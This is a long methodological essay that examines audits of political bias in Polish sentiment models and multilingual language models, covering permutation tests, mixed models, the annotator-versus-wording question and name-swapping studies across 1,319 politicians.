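The usual significance tests for a regression assume that its errors follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify with 22 cases. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore used a permutation test for the regression as a whole. If party and gender have nothing to do with the scores, it shouldn't matter which politician has which score. So they shuffled the 22 scores at random among the politicians, refitted the regression and recorded how well it fit. They did this 100,000 times, since there are about 10²¹ possible orders, too many to try them all. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real data. For bare names, about 800 shuffles did, which gives p = 0.008. For neutral sentences, about 4,900 did, which puts the p-value just under the 5% limit.

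The test is needed because a regression with so many predictors and so few cases fits quite well even when the predictors are unrelated to the scores. In an unweighted regression with normal errors, the average R² under pure chance is *k* / (*n* − 1), or 5/21 ≈ 0.24, and R² exceeds 0.47 one time in twenty. The R² of 0.52 for neutral sentences is therefore only a little above what chance could produce, even though it means the regression explains about half of the variation. The values for bare names and charged sentences are further from that limit. When Plisiecki later ran the same regression on a differently built sentiment model, R² was between 0.08 and 0.14, below the average expected from chance.

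A textbook F-test on the audit's R² values would give p-values of about 0.002 for bare names, 0.03 for neutral sentences and 0.002 for charged ones. The permutation p-values are all larger, and the one for charged sentences, 0.018, is about nine times as large, so the researchers were right not to rely on the F-test. The uneven weights are a likely reason for the difference. When a few names carry much of the weight, a shuffle that gives them unusual scores can produce a high R².

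The permutation test rejects the claim that neither party nor gender is related to the scores, so it does not test party alone. With only the coalition dummies in the regression, R² for bare names was 0.485 and the permutation p-value was 0.051. Plisiecki and colleagues then compared several sets of predictors on the bare names, chose the one with the highest adjusted R² (coalition plus gender), and used it everywhere else. This is a defensible way to choose a model, but a p-value calculated after the choice is somewhat too low.

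Party seems to matter even after controlling for gender. For bare names, gender alone gives an R² of 0.109, and adding the four coalition dummies raises it to 0.655. An F-test of that increase gives p ≈ 0.003. Even if the correct p-value is several times larger, as the comparison above suggests it might be, the result would probably still be significant. The published tables don't allow the same calculation for the sentences, so the evidence there for a party effect specifically comes from the individual coefficients.

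The three regressions use the same 22 people, the same weights and a single trained network, so they also shouldn't be counted as three separate confirmations. If the network has an odd association with the name "Kaczyński", perhaps because some training texts are about his late twin brother, it can affect the results of all three. A related problem affects two of the regressions in Plisiecki's follow-up, which stack the three kinds of text into 66 rows. They include a term for the kind of text but none for the politician, so their ordinary standard errors treat three scores for Tusk as if they came from three different people.

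### What the p-value is about

Significance tests are strange in this setting because the sentiment model is deterministic and gives the name "Donald Tusk" the same score every time. If the question is only whether this model gives these politicians different scores in these sentences, the answer is yes, with no uncertainty. Uncertainty arises when a researcher makes a more general claim, such as that the model favours Civic Coalition's politicians over the United Right's, including those the audit didn't test, in sentences not yet written. For that claim, the politicians and the sentences are both samples, and the statistics should allow for sampling uncertainty in both.

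Herbert Clark described this problem in psychology in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would test many people on a short list of words and then draw conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed only for differences among the people, though a different list of words might have given a different result. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson ran simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as the researcher intended. A test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would then give one about half the time.

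Judd, Westfall and Kenny made the same complaint about their own field in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Their example is an experiment that uses pictures of particular Black and white people to represent whole groups. The analysis seldom considers that other pictures could have been used. Politicians' names represent parties in much the same way. As Wolsiefer and colleagues explain, an analysis that ignores variation among stimuli supports conclusions only about the stimuli used in the experiment.

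The audit avoids half of this problem because its standard errors reflect the differences among politicians, though not those among sentences. The standard errors would have been far too small if the researchers had entered all 176 scores from a set of eight sentences as separate cases, without accounting for each politician appearing eight times.

### A model with random effects

A mixed model would use every score and estimate both kinds of variation. It is called "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, which are coefficients like those in the table, with random effects, which are deviations that the model treats as draws from a distribution. For politician *i* in sentence *j*, one could write

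scoreᵢⱼ = β₀ + party and gender effects + uᵢ + vⱼ + gₚⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ is how far a politician's score differs from what party and gender predict, vⱼ is how positive a sentence is across all politicians, and gₚⱼ is how much more or less a sentence favours party *p* than the average sentence does.

These terms matter to different degrees. The sentence's general tone, vⱼ, makes no difference to a comparison of parties, because every politician appears in every sentence. "[Name] likes to read books before bedtime" may be a cheerful sentence, but it is equally cheerful for Kaczyński and Tusk. The important addition is gₚⱼ. If the gap between two parties varies among sentences with a standard deviation of τ, then with eight sentences

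(new standard error)² ≈ (old standard error)² + τ²/8

If the gap between Civic Coalition and the United Right in neutral sentences had a τ of 3 points, it would be 1 point in some sentences and 7 in others. The standard error would rise from 1.80 to 2.09, and the coefficient of 3.71 would be 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.1. The change is modest, but the result was already borderline. The figure of 3 points is invented, because τ can't be estimated from the published averages. Seshadri and colleagues found that rewording a sentence often changed whether a gender gap was significant, which suggests that τ is unlikely to be zero.

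A mixed model could also directly test whether political content makes the bias more systematic. It could fit all 352 scores together, from 22 politicians in 16 sentences, and let the party gap differ between neutral and charged sentences. This would be better than comparing R² values from separate regressions.

The statistical model would not enlarge the sample of politicians. Konfederacja would still have only two, too few for any technique to estimate how much the party's politicians vary. Eight sentences are also too few to estimate τ precisely. The statistical model also would not account for differences between training runs. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with different associations, especially for rare names, and the audit tested only one trained version of its main sentiment model. Testing more names, more sentences and several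 retrained copies would address these limits better than changing the formula.

### How large the bias is

Plisiecki and colleagues describe the size of the bias in two ways that seem to contradict each other. They write that a politician's surname can change the score of a single text by up to 6 points, or half a standard deviation, but they report differences of 1.55 and 1.87 standard deviations between party groups. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and anything above 0.8 a large one.

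Both figures use Cohen's *d*, a difference divided by a standard deviation, but the standard deviations are different. The figure for a single text compares the name's influence with the spread of scores among texts. Six points at *d* = 0.5 implies a spread of 12 points, which the audit doesn't explain. The model's scores for its own test texts had a standard deviation of 22, which would make 6 points a *d* of about 0.27. "Up to 6" is also a little low, since the coefficients for Third Way and Konfederacja in neutral sentences are 9.09 and 8.37. Still, the name changes a text's score by much less than texts ordinarily differ from each other.

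The figures for party groups compare Civic Coalition with the United Right and divide by the spread among politicians within the groups:

names alone: 5.47 / 3.53 = 1.55

charged sentences: 2.30 / 1.23 = 1.87

The audit labels the second of these "modified names", but 2.30 is Civic Coalition's coefficient for charged sentences. The 5.47 comes from the regression without gender, so it differs slightly from the 5.83 in the table. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.55 means that a randomly chosen Civic Coalition politician outscores a randomly chosen United Right politician 86% of the time, and a *d* of 1.87 means that this happens 91% of the time.

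These large values show that the error has the same direction for most of a party's politicians. Including more politicians in a comparison of parties therefore won't cancel out the error, whereas it would if the errors for different names were unrelated.

But *d*, like R², can be larger even when the gap in points is smaller, and the gap is what distorts a researcher's results. Suppose someone compares charged texts about Civic Coalition with charged texts about the United Right, the two sets are equal in tone, and individual texts vary with a standard deviation of 22. The false gap of 2.30 points would be statistically significant about half the time with 700 texts per party, and almost always with several thousand. A gap of 5.47 points, as for bare names, would be significant about half the time with only about 125 texts per party.

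How serious this is depends on the size of the real difference. An error of 2 or 3 points is tolerable if a researcher finds that one party's coverage is 15 points more negative, but a reported difference of 2 points may be entirely the model's bias. *Words, Vectors, and Feelings* (Plisiecki, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes the audit, similarly argues that a bias of this size would probably matter little in most commercial uses but could lead psychological research to false conclusions. The bias also weakens when few texts name a politician. If only one text in five does, and the others are free of bias, the false gap of 2.30 points falls to about half a point.

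## Where the bias comes from: annotators, training texts and earlier training

The Polish model could have learned to give United Right politicians lower scores in three ways. Its annotators may have disliked those politicians and rated posts about them too harshly. The posts about them may have been more hostile, so that their names often appeared next to negative language. Or the network may have already learned the association from the general Polish text that other developers first trained it on. Plisiecki and colleagues mainly blame the annotators. Their retraining experiment is good evidence that much of the bias came from the labelled posts, but it can't show whether the annotators' ratings or the posts' wording was responsible.

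### The annotators and their task

The 20 annotators were psychology students who followed Polish politics. Their average age was just under 24, 80% were women, and 70% were in their fourth or fifth year, which counts as graduate level in Poland. Plisiecki and colleagues report that each annotator rated 500 texts a week for five weeks. Five randomly chosen annotators rated each text, first for six emotions and then for valence and arousal (how calm or agitated it is). The annotation cost about $2,400.

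Annotators rated valence on a row of five drawings that ran from a depressed figure to an excited one. The instructions told them to think about the positive or negative emotion "you read in a given text", but didn't specify whose emotion. If an opponent gleefully announces a minister's resignation, the writer is happy and the minister presumably isn't. An annotator choosing whose emotion to rate may be influenced by their opinion of the minister without noticing.

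The annotators agreed moderately well. The reliability of a single valence rating was 0.60, so about 60% of the variation in ratings came from differences between texts and the rest from disagreement and noise. Plisiecki and colleagues treat this limited agreement as evidence that the bias came from the annotators' perceptions rather than the texts.

That doesn't follow, because the model learned from the average of five ratings, which had a reliability of 0.88. Averaging removes much of what annotators disagree about and keeps what they share. If all five dislike Kaczyński and mark a post about him down, the reliability statistic doesn't distinguish their shared dislike from agreement about hostile wording. So a reliability of 0.60 is compatible with either explanation.

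### What is known about their politics

Five months after the labelling, the researchers sent the annotators an anonymous, voluntary questionnaire with two items from the European Social Survey. Fifteen of the 20 replied. Plisiecki and colleagues give the results in the preprint:

| Response | Government should reduce income differences | Gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish |
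|---|---|---|
| Definitely agree | 4 | 13 |
| Agree | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Disagree | 5 | 0 |
| Definitely disagree | 0 | 0 |

The annotators who replied were socially progressive and divided on economics. The researchers acknowledge that progressive views fit poorly with Konfederacja's high scores. They suggest that the annotators may have generally disliked the government and may also have resembled opposition voters. Polish survey data show that opposition parties' voters have views closer to each other's than to their own parties' programmes, while United Right voters are more conservative on culture and further left on economics. This explanation is possible, but the survey data are weak evidence of how 20 students felt about Sławomir Mentzen.

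The questionnaire had no question about how the annotators voted or what they thought of the government. Because it was anonymous, nobody can link the answers to the ratings. The published article calls this evidence "tentative". In the follow-up, Plisiecki writes more confidently of biases "aligned with the political orientation of the annotators", but the questionnaire doesn't establish that alignment.

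The ratings would allow a better test. The training set contained 459 texts that named the politicians in the audit, so the annotators produced about 2,295 valence ratings of such texts, or about 115 each. Because texts were assigned to annotators at random, a researcher could check whether some annotators rated posts about the United Right in particular more harshly than others did. The test would miss a bias shared by all 20 annotators, but it would show whether their individual politics affected the ratings.

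### Coders do respond to party labels

An Austrian experiment gives evidence that a party's name can change how trained people label a text. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the party names and attributed each statement at random to the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP, the radical-right FPÖ or no party. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence with "Social Democrats" in place of "Greens". The coders labelled each statement as for immigration, against it, or neutral or unclear.

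The Greens' label multiplied the odds of a more pro-immigration code by about 3.3, and the FPÖ's label multiplied them by about 0.4. These figures come from the coefficients 1.18 and −0.92, which Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) reprint in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* before repeating the experiment with language models. The Greens' label raised the probability of a "positive" code by 22 percentage points. The article's abstract seems to give the opposite direction for the FPÖ, but its appendix agrees with the figures here. The two mainstream parties' labels had no detectable effect, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change in the odds of up to about 50%.

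Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on the party when a statement is ambiguous. Their appendix gives this only limited support. When they let the effect of each label differ between clear and ambiguous statements, none of the differences was significant. But even if a label influences coders equally on all statements, it will change more codes when a statement is close to the line between two categories. Many social media posts are probably close to such a line, since they are short and the annotators saw them without the surrounding conversation.

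The experiment makes it more believable that the Polish annotators reacted to names, despite instructions to rate the text. It doesn't show that they acted on their own political preferences. The Austrian coders seem to have used what they knew about the parties, and it is reasonable to guess that a vague Green statement on immigration is favorable. A Polish annotator could similarly read a vague post about Kaczyński as angry because most posts about him are angry, even if the annotator votes for him. The Austrian results also fit the Polish audit poorly in one respect, because the clearest gap in the audit is between the two largest political camps, while the labels of Austria's two mainstream parties made no measurable difference.

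### How a name gets a score

According to the researchers, the network learns the bias from annotators who see a politician's name and rate the post a little lower than its words deserve. Training treats these ratings as correct. Because they are lower than the ratings of similar posts without the name, the network learns to associate the name with a lower rating. After many such examples, the name alone lowers the score.

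Hostile wording can produce the same result without any bias in the annotators. A human reader will probably hear the sarcasm in an invented post such as "Kaczyński has explained the economy to us again" and correctly rate it as negative. A small network may detect nothing negative in "explained" or "economy", so the rating is again lower than the network predicts, and the name is the best available clue.

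Hostile wording around a name can lead the network to use the name as a shortcut only if it processes the other words imperfectly, which it does. Its correlation of 0.87 with the annotators' averages means that it accounts for about 76% of their variation. With a reliability of 0.88, around 12% is noise that no model could predict. Roughly another 12% reflects something real in the posts that the network misses, and names could help it predict some of that.

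### Public trust and the tone of the posts

Plisiecki and colleagues tried to exclude other explanations by adding two more variables to the regressions on bare names. One was the public's trust in each politician, from the same polls that supplied the names. The other was the average valence rating of the training texts that mentioned the politician. Used alone, they explained less than coalition did:

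| Predictor of the score for a bare name | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 0.485 | 0.364 |
| Public trust | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| Mean rating of texts that mention the politician | 0.175 | 0.134 |

The adjusted figures are the fairer comparison because coalition uses four predictors and each of the others uses only one. Adding trust and mean rating to the regression with coalition and gender raised R² only from 0.655 to 0.676 and reduced the gap between Civic Coalition and the United Right from 5.83 points to 5.16.

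They conclude from the trust result that the bias reflects the views of an unrepresentative group and not of Polish society. That may be right, but the people who wrote the posts were unrepresentative too. The posts came largely from politicians, journalists from both political camps, and campaign organisations. The organisations included the Women's Strike, which led protests against abortion restrictions under the United Right, and Iustitia, a judges' association that fought the same government's changes to the courts. Public trust is a poor measure of how such people write about politicians, so its weak effect isn't evidence that the bias came from the annotators rather than the texts.

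The published article states that the check on mean ratings "rules out" explanations based on the texts. But the ratings only weakly predicted the model's scores, and this counts as much against the researchers' own explanation, annotator bias, as against the one they reject. The ratings came from the same 20 annotators. If they had marked down posts about the United Right, the mean ratings would include that bias and should predict the model's scores well.

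The coefficients reveal more about these ratings than the article reports. When a control variable enters a regression, each coalition's coefficient falls by the control's coefficient times the difference in the control between that coalition and the reference group. Konfederacja's coefficient fell from 6.15 to 4.91 when the mean rating entered with a coefficient of 0.037, so

(6.15 − 4.91) / 0.037 ≈ 33 points

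This is how much higher the annotators rated texts about Konfederacja's politicians than texts about United Right men. The same calculation gives about 16 points for Third Way, 9 for New Left and 4 for Civic Coalition. (The regressions that also include trust give nearly the same four numbers.)

Texts about United Right men got the lowest ratings, as both explanations require, but the differences between parties don't match those in the model's scores. Texts about Civic Coalition were only 4 points more positive than those about United Right, yet the model scored its politicians' bare names almost 6 points higher. Texts about Konfederacja were 33 points more positive, but its politicians' names also scored only about 6 points higher. The 33-point figure is based on only about 15 mentions, and some may be self-promotion, since the researchers collected posts from Mentzen's and Bosak's own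 accounts. A network can learn to associate a campaign post's positive rating with its cheerful words rather than with the politician's name.

A name's score should depend on the part of the rating that the network can't predict from the other words. A mean rating is the wrong control because it mixes that part with everything else in the post. The mean is also noisy. Average ratings of texts had a standard deviation of 27 points, so for a politician with eight mentions the mean has a standard error of nearly 10. The check does weaken the idea that the model just repeats the average tone of posts about each politician, but it doesn't rule out subtler effects of the wording.

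### Retraining without the politicians

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Plisiecki and colleagues. They searched the training set for the politicians' surnames, checked by hand whether each text referred to the right person, and removed the 459 that did (just under 6% of the 7,999 texts). They then trained a second model with the same settings and repeated the audit.

| | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Charged sentences |
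|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (United Right men) | 49.48 (0.51) | 53.85 (1.14) | 45.09 (0.34) |
| Third Way | 3.70 (1.79) | 5.93 (4.00) | 0.77 (1.20) |
| Konfederacja | 2.69 (2.35) | 4.64 (5.26) | 0.41 (1.58) |
| Civic Coalition | 1.55 (0.99) | 0.87 (2.21) | 0.75 (0.66) |
| New Left | 0.76 (1.94) | 3.38 (4.34) | 0.90 (1.30) |
| Woman | 6.47 (2.63) | 7.74 (5.90) | 0.77 (1.77) |
| R² | 0.421 | 0.224 | 0.104 |
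| Permutation p-value | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.202 |

Every coalition gap shrank. Civic Coalition's gap fell from 5.83 points to 1.55 on bare names and from 2.30 to 0.75 in charged sentences. The share of variation in charged sentences explained by coalition and gender fell from about two thirds to a tenth, less than the roughly 24% expected from meaningless predictors.

Most of the change came from United Right men. Their predicted score for bare names rose by 4.1 points, while Civic Coalition's stayed almost the same, at about 51. In charged sentences, United Right men gained 1.2 points and all four opposition groups lost a little. The removed texts seem to have mainly lowered the scores of the governing coalition's names and done little to raise the opposition's. This makes sense, since well over half of the mentions were of United Right men.

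The article describes the reduction as significant without testing it directly. A loss of significance doesn't establish this, because one estimate can be significant at the 5% level and another not, even when the two hardly differ. For Civic Coalition on bare names, the gap fell by 4.28 points. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that change would be about 1.6 even if the errors of the two estimates were unrelated, so the drop is probably more than sampling noise among politicians. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other three opposition groups.

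The permutation p-value of 0.202 for charged sentences looks too low for an R² of 0.104. Plisiecki's follow-up reports a p-value of 0.793 for another model with an R² of 0.103 and the same number of politicians and predictors. None of the three p-values in the table is below 0.05, so an error here wouldn't change the conclusion. The experiment also lacks a control for chance differences between training runs, such as a model retrained without 459 randomly chosen texts.

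### The labels and the wording left together

Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that the annotators caused the bias. Removing each text took a name, the words around it and the annotators' rating out of the training data together. This would reduce the bias just as much whether the model had learned to score United Right names lower from biased ratings or from sarcasm and hostile wording.

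The published article moves between a claim about the data and a claim about the annotators. It states that the bias has a "causal link to the training data", which the experiment supports. It also attributes a substantial part of the bias to the annotations "in a causal manner", but that claim depends on the researchers' other arguments: the weak effects of trust and mean ratings, the moderate agreement and the questionnaire. None of these separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of the texts' wording. The annotators' reactions remain a plausible explanation, which the Austrian experiment supports somewhat, but the audit doesn't establish it.

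An experiment that changed the ratings and kept the texts could separate the two. New annotators could rate the 459 posts, with half of them seeing the politician's name and the other half seeing "[politician]" in its place. The difference between the two sets of ratings would measure how much people react to the name. The researchers could then put the original posts back into the training set, names included, with the ratings from people who hadn't seen the names. If the party gap returned at full size, the wording would be responsible. If it stayed small, the original annotators' reactions to the names would be the better explanation. (Some readers would guess the missing name, and others would miss sarcasm that depends on it, so the separation wouldn't be perfect.)

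The original labelling cost about five cents per text per annotator, so five ratings of both versions of every post would cost only around $220.

### The language around politicians elsewhere

The wording explanation requires that people write differently about politicians of different parties. That is to be expected on social media, but it may also be true of text meant to be neutral. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2024) examined how English Wikipedia articles use 1,628 terms with political connotations. Most are names of people and organisations, and some people appear under two terms, such as "Bernie Sanders" and "Senator Sanders". Rozado sampled an average of 106 paragraphs per term and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label the sentiment toward the term as positive, neutral or negative.

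Right-leaning American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists appeared in somewhat more negative contexts than left-leaning ones. So did right-leaning prime ministers of Western countries. The prime ministers compared included Poland's since 2000, among them Tusk, Kaczyński, Szydło and Morawiecki. The difference was negligible for British MPs, and there was none for American think tanks.

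GPT-3.5 Turbo did the labelling with the names in view, so if it was biased against right-leaning names, it could have produced the pattern from even-handed paragraphs. Rozado also ran an analysis that avoids this problem. It used word2vec, which represents each word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Rozado trained it on Wikipedia alone and measured how close each political name was to positive and negative words from a standard list. In most categories, left-leaning names were closer to the positive words.

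That is evidence of a real difference in language, though not necessarily an unfair one. An accurate article about a politician convicted of fraud will contain negative words. Whether or not the difference is fair, a sentiment model can learn from it to associate a name with negative language.

### What the network knew beforehand

Text like Wikipedia can also affect a sentiment model before any annotator is involved. Vallejo Vera and Driggers argue that if a party's name often appears in certain contexts in a language model's initial training text, the model will associate the party with those contexts. Rozado looked for signs of this by comparing the Wikipedia associations with those in OpenAI's numerical representations of the same names, and found a mild to moderate correlation. OpenAI probably trained on Wikipedia, but Rozado acknowledges that newspapers could have influenced both Wikipedia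 and OpenAI's representations.

In the Polish audit, the gaps that remained after the 459 texts were removed give a rough upper limit on how much the initial training alone could have contributed. About a quarter of Civic Coalition's gap on bare names remained, and nearly two thirds of Third Way's, but the Third Way estimate depends on few mentions and is very imprecise.

The initial training may not account for all of the remaining bias. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that posts about Lech Kaczyński, the late president and twin brother of Jarosław, stayed in the training set. Posts that criticised the governing party without naming any of the 24 politicians presumably stayed too. If the network already associated Jarosław Kaczyński with that party from its earlier training, it could transfer the negative scores it learned from these labelled posts to his name.

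Researchers could test the effect of the initial training separately by fine-tuning the same Polish network on emotion ratings of texts with no political content, such as film reviews, and then having it score the politicians' names. Neither the annotators' politics nor hostile political posts could then affect the scores through the fine-tuning, so a party gap that appeared consistently over several training runs would have to come from what the network had learned earlier.

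## Swapping names in the same sentence: tests of language models at scale

A few unusual names or sentences could account for much of what the Polish audit found. Elbouanani and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale, putting the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and having seven language models label every version in six languages. Their method goes back to perturbation sensitivity analysis, which Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced in 2019 to test models that score sentiment and toxicity.

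### Measuring a name's influence

To "perturb" a text here means to change one part of it and see how far the model's output moves. Prabhakaran and colleagues did this by replacing pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial people, whom they picked by how often Wikipedia users edit their pages. Write f(x) for the score of the original comment and f(xₙ) for its score with name n. They define four measures:

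- **Score sensitivity** belongs to a single name. It is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments, so it shows whether the name raises or lowers scores.
- **Score deviation** is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments.
- **Score range** is the gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores across the names, also averaged over comments.
- **Label distance** applies when a model sorts comments into two classes, such as toxic and not toxic. It measures how much the set of toxic comments changes when a name replaces the pronoun.

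Label distance compares the set of comments a model labels toxic in their original form with the set it labels toxic after a name is swapped in. It is 1 minus the ratio of comments in both sets to comments in either. Suppose a model labels 100 original comments toxic. With a certain name swapped in, it labels 90 of those and 10 others toxic. The two sets share 90 of 110 comments, so the distance is 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18.

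The 0.36 to 0.42 already given for the sentiment model, on a scale from −1 to +1, is its score range. Its score deviation was only 0.07 to 0.08. The range looks alarming because it compares the two most extreme names, and it grows as researchers add names. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3 standard deviations with ten names and 6.5 with a thousand. The deviation has no such problem, which makes it the better figure for comparing studies. On a 100-point scale, it comes to about 4 points, close to the spread among politicians that the Polish audit found for bare names and neutral sentences. (The comparison is loose, because the Polish researchers averaged over sentences first.)

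Names affected the toxicity scores less. The average effect of a single name on Reddit comments ranged from about −0.02 to a little over +0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and politicians and actors tended to raise toxicity more than musicians and athletes. But the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the score required to count as toxic, so shifts of a few hundredths can change many labels. The label distance stayed high even at strict thresholds, although names had less effect on the scores of more toxic comments (the correlation of −0.48 mentioned earlier). This is probably because few comments pass a strict threshold, so a few changed labels make up a large share of them.

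### The test with 1,319 politicians

Elbouanani and colleagues asked for target-oriented sentiment, the sentiment a sentence expresses toward one named person. They took politicians from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and kept those mentioned most often in a large archive of news articles. More than a quarter of these came from the United States, so they limited the number from each country and took more from the rarer political groups. The final list covers eight alignments: far left, left, centre-left, centre, centre-right, right, far right, and "big tent" for parties that span the spectrum or are hard to place.

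The sentences came from MAD-TSC, a collection of European news with human labels for the sentiment toward a named target. AI4Europe's *MAD-TSC* reports 5,110 entries, drawn from professionally translated articles. Elbouanani and colleagues selected 150 each of positive, neutral and negative sentences, and rejected any that could only be about one person. This ruled out a sentence about "IMF director Christine Lagarde" and one with the nickname "Merkozy" for Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy.

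They wrote a male and a female version of each sentence, so that "his speech" became "her speech" for a woman. This avoids the mismatched verbs that may have affected the Polish audit. They used the existing translations for French and Spanish, and machine translations corrected by native speakers for Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

Each prompt asked for one word (positive, neutral or negative) and included nine sentences with the correct labels as examples, three for each label. The researchers had also tried prompts with six examples and with none, and compared all three versions by F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Nine examples worked best across languages and raised Mistral-7B's F1 in Arabic from 0.38 to 0.53. The best F1 with this prompt was only 0.74, so the models mislabelled many sentences even with the original names.

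Each model labeled 450 sentences with each of 1,319 names, producing 593,550 labels per language. Seven models in six languages produced almost 25 million labels in total. When comparing political groups, however, the sample size is the number of politicians, which averages about 165 per alignment. That is still far more than the two who represented Konfederacja in the Polish audit. With 450 sentences, no single sentence can affect the averages much.

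### Inconsistency and what it leaves out

A language model that returns one of three words has no score to subtract, so Elbouanani and colleagues measure how mixed its labels are. For each sentence, they calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of names for which the model gives label *k*. The inconsistency of a model in a language is the average of H over the 450 sentences. If a model ignores names, every sentence gets a single label and the inconsistency is zero.

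Suppose a model labels a sentence neutral for 90% of the names and negative for 10%. With logarithms to base 2,

H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

Elbouanani and colleagues don't state which logarithm base they used. With natural logarithms, the same sentence would have an entropy of 0.33. The base also changes the highest possible entropy, which is 1.58 for base 2 and 1.10 for natural logarithms, but it doesn't change which model is more inconsistent.

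The inconsistency was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language, though one changed label in one sentence is enough to produce that result. The measure also includes any effect of "his" and "her", because the sentences for men and women differ in these words as well as in the name.

The more important limitation is that entropy doesn't depend on which label is in the minority or who receives it. The value is 0.47 whether the minority label is negative or positive. In the example, about 132 of the 1,319 politicians get "negative". If they are scattered evenly over the political spectrum, every alignment has the same average and there is only noise, not political bias. If they all belong to a far-right group of 165, the entropy is still 0.47, but 80% of that group gets a negative label and nobody else does.

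Finding political bias requires averaging the labels by the politicians' alignment, with negative counted as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1. A gap of 0.1 between two politicians' averages means that their labels differ by one step in a tenth of the sentences, if all the differences go in the same direction.

### A tilt to the left and lower scores at both ends

Left, centre-left and centrist politicians received higher average scores than right and far-right politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues graph the averages and report significance tests for every pair of alignments. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each politician in one group with each politician in another and measures how often the first has the higher score. The table gives four of these comparisons for English. "Yes" means the difference was significant at the 1% level.

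| Model | Left above right | Left above centre-right | Left above far left | Right above far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | yes | yes | no | no (reverse) |
| Llama 3-70B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3-8B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral-7B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen-72B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen-7B | yes | yes | yes | yes |

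All seven models scored the left above the right. Their developers are American, Chinese, French and Canadian, so the bias doesn't come from one company's training.

The results look like a mixture of two biases, one in favour of the left and one against both extremes. Five of the seven models scored far-left politicians significantly below left-wing ones, so scores did not simply rise the further left a politician stood. Mistral-7B even scored centre-right politicians above far-left ones, and about the same as left-wing ones. The gap between "left" and "far right" is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error a researcher should expect when comparing a social democratic party with a moderate conservative one.

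GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, didn't score the far left below the left, and it scored right-wing politicians below far-right ones. But its published test results in English and Chinese are identical to four decimal places in every cell. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the results for one of the two languages are missing. The Arabic results are different but show the same reversal between right and far right, so the mistake probably didn't cause the reversal.

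The researchers also placed parties on a grid with an economic axis and a social one, and averaged the politicians' scores in each part of the grid. Centrist parties and left-wing, socially liberal parties had the highest scores, and right-wing, authoritarian parties had the lowest. This agrees with earlier studies that gave language models political questionnaires. The agreement is useful because a model's answers to a questionnaire may have little to do with how it labels a news sentence.

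### Individual politicians

The scores for individuals reveal a list that goes well beyond current party politics. Among the highest were Giovanni Falcone (+0.14), an Italian judge who prosecuted the Mafia, John F. Kennedy (+0.13), the American civil rights activist Fannie Lou Hamer (+0.12) and Jacinda Ardern (+0.12), a former prime minister of New Zealand. Among the lowest were:

- Adolf Hitler, −0.81
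- Heinrich Himmler, −0.55
- Nick Griffin, former leader of the British National Party, −0.36
- Joseph Stalin, −0.34
- Marine Le Pen, −0.28
- Donald Trump, −0.23

The gap between Ardern and Trump is 0.35, or one label step in about a third of the sentences.

Le Pen's score may partly come from the prompt. One of the nine examples mentions voters who had backed "the discourse espoused by Marine Le Pen" and is labelled "negative", though little in its wording is hostile to her. This example preceded every sentence the models labelled, so they could have learned from it to treat her name, and perhaps the far right generally, as negative. Merkel also appears in the examples, but with one positive label and two negative ones.

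### Does the far-right average depend on Hitler?

Political scientists don't need a model to treat Hitler and Ardern alike. If the far right's low average came mostly from Nazi leaders, that average would be irrelevant to a study of today's parties.

It can't have come mostly from them. Their scores of −0.81 and −0.55 would lower the average of a group of 165 politicians by only 0.008. The significance tests are even less sensitive to them, because the Mann–Whitney test uses ranks. Hitler ranks as the lowest-scoring politician no matter how far he is below the next one. The far-left group may contain similar figures, since Stalin is also on the list.

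In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese on 984 politicians, as well as on countries and companies. In the four political tasks, the models judged the sentiment toward a politician, the politician's leadership, the intent behind their policy, and the seriousness of their misconduct. The researchers had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task instead of taking them from the press, and told it that the wording alone should determine the right label.

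They also changed the measure. For each sentence, they use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels to calculate an expected score, which can register a shift too small to change the label. Then they subtract the average over all politicians and divide by the standard deviation:

δ = (score with this name − average score over names) / standard deviation over names

This puts every task on the same scale, but it also gives a sentence in which names hardly matter as much weight as one in which they matter a great deal. The results therefore show how politicians compare with each other, but not how many labels would change.

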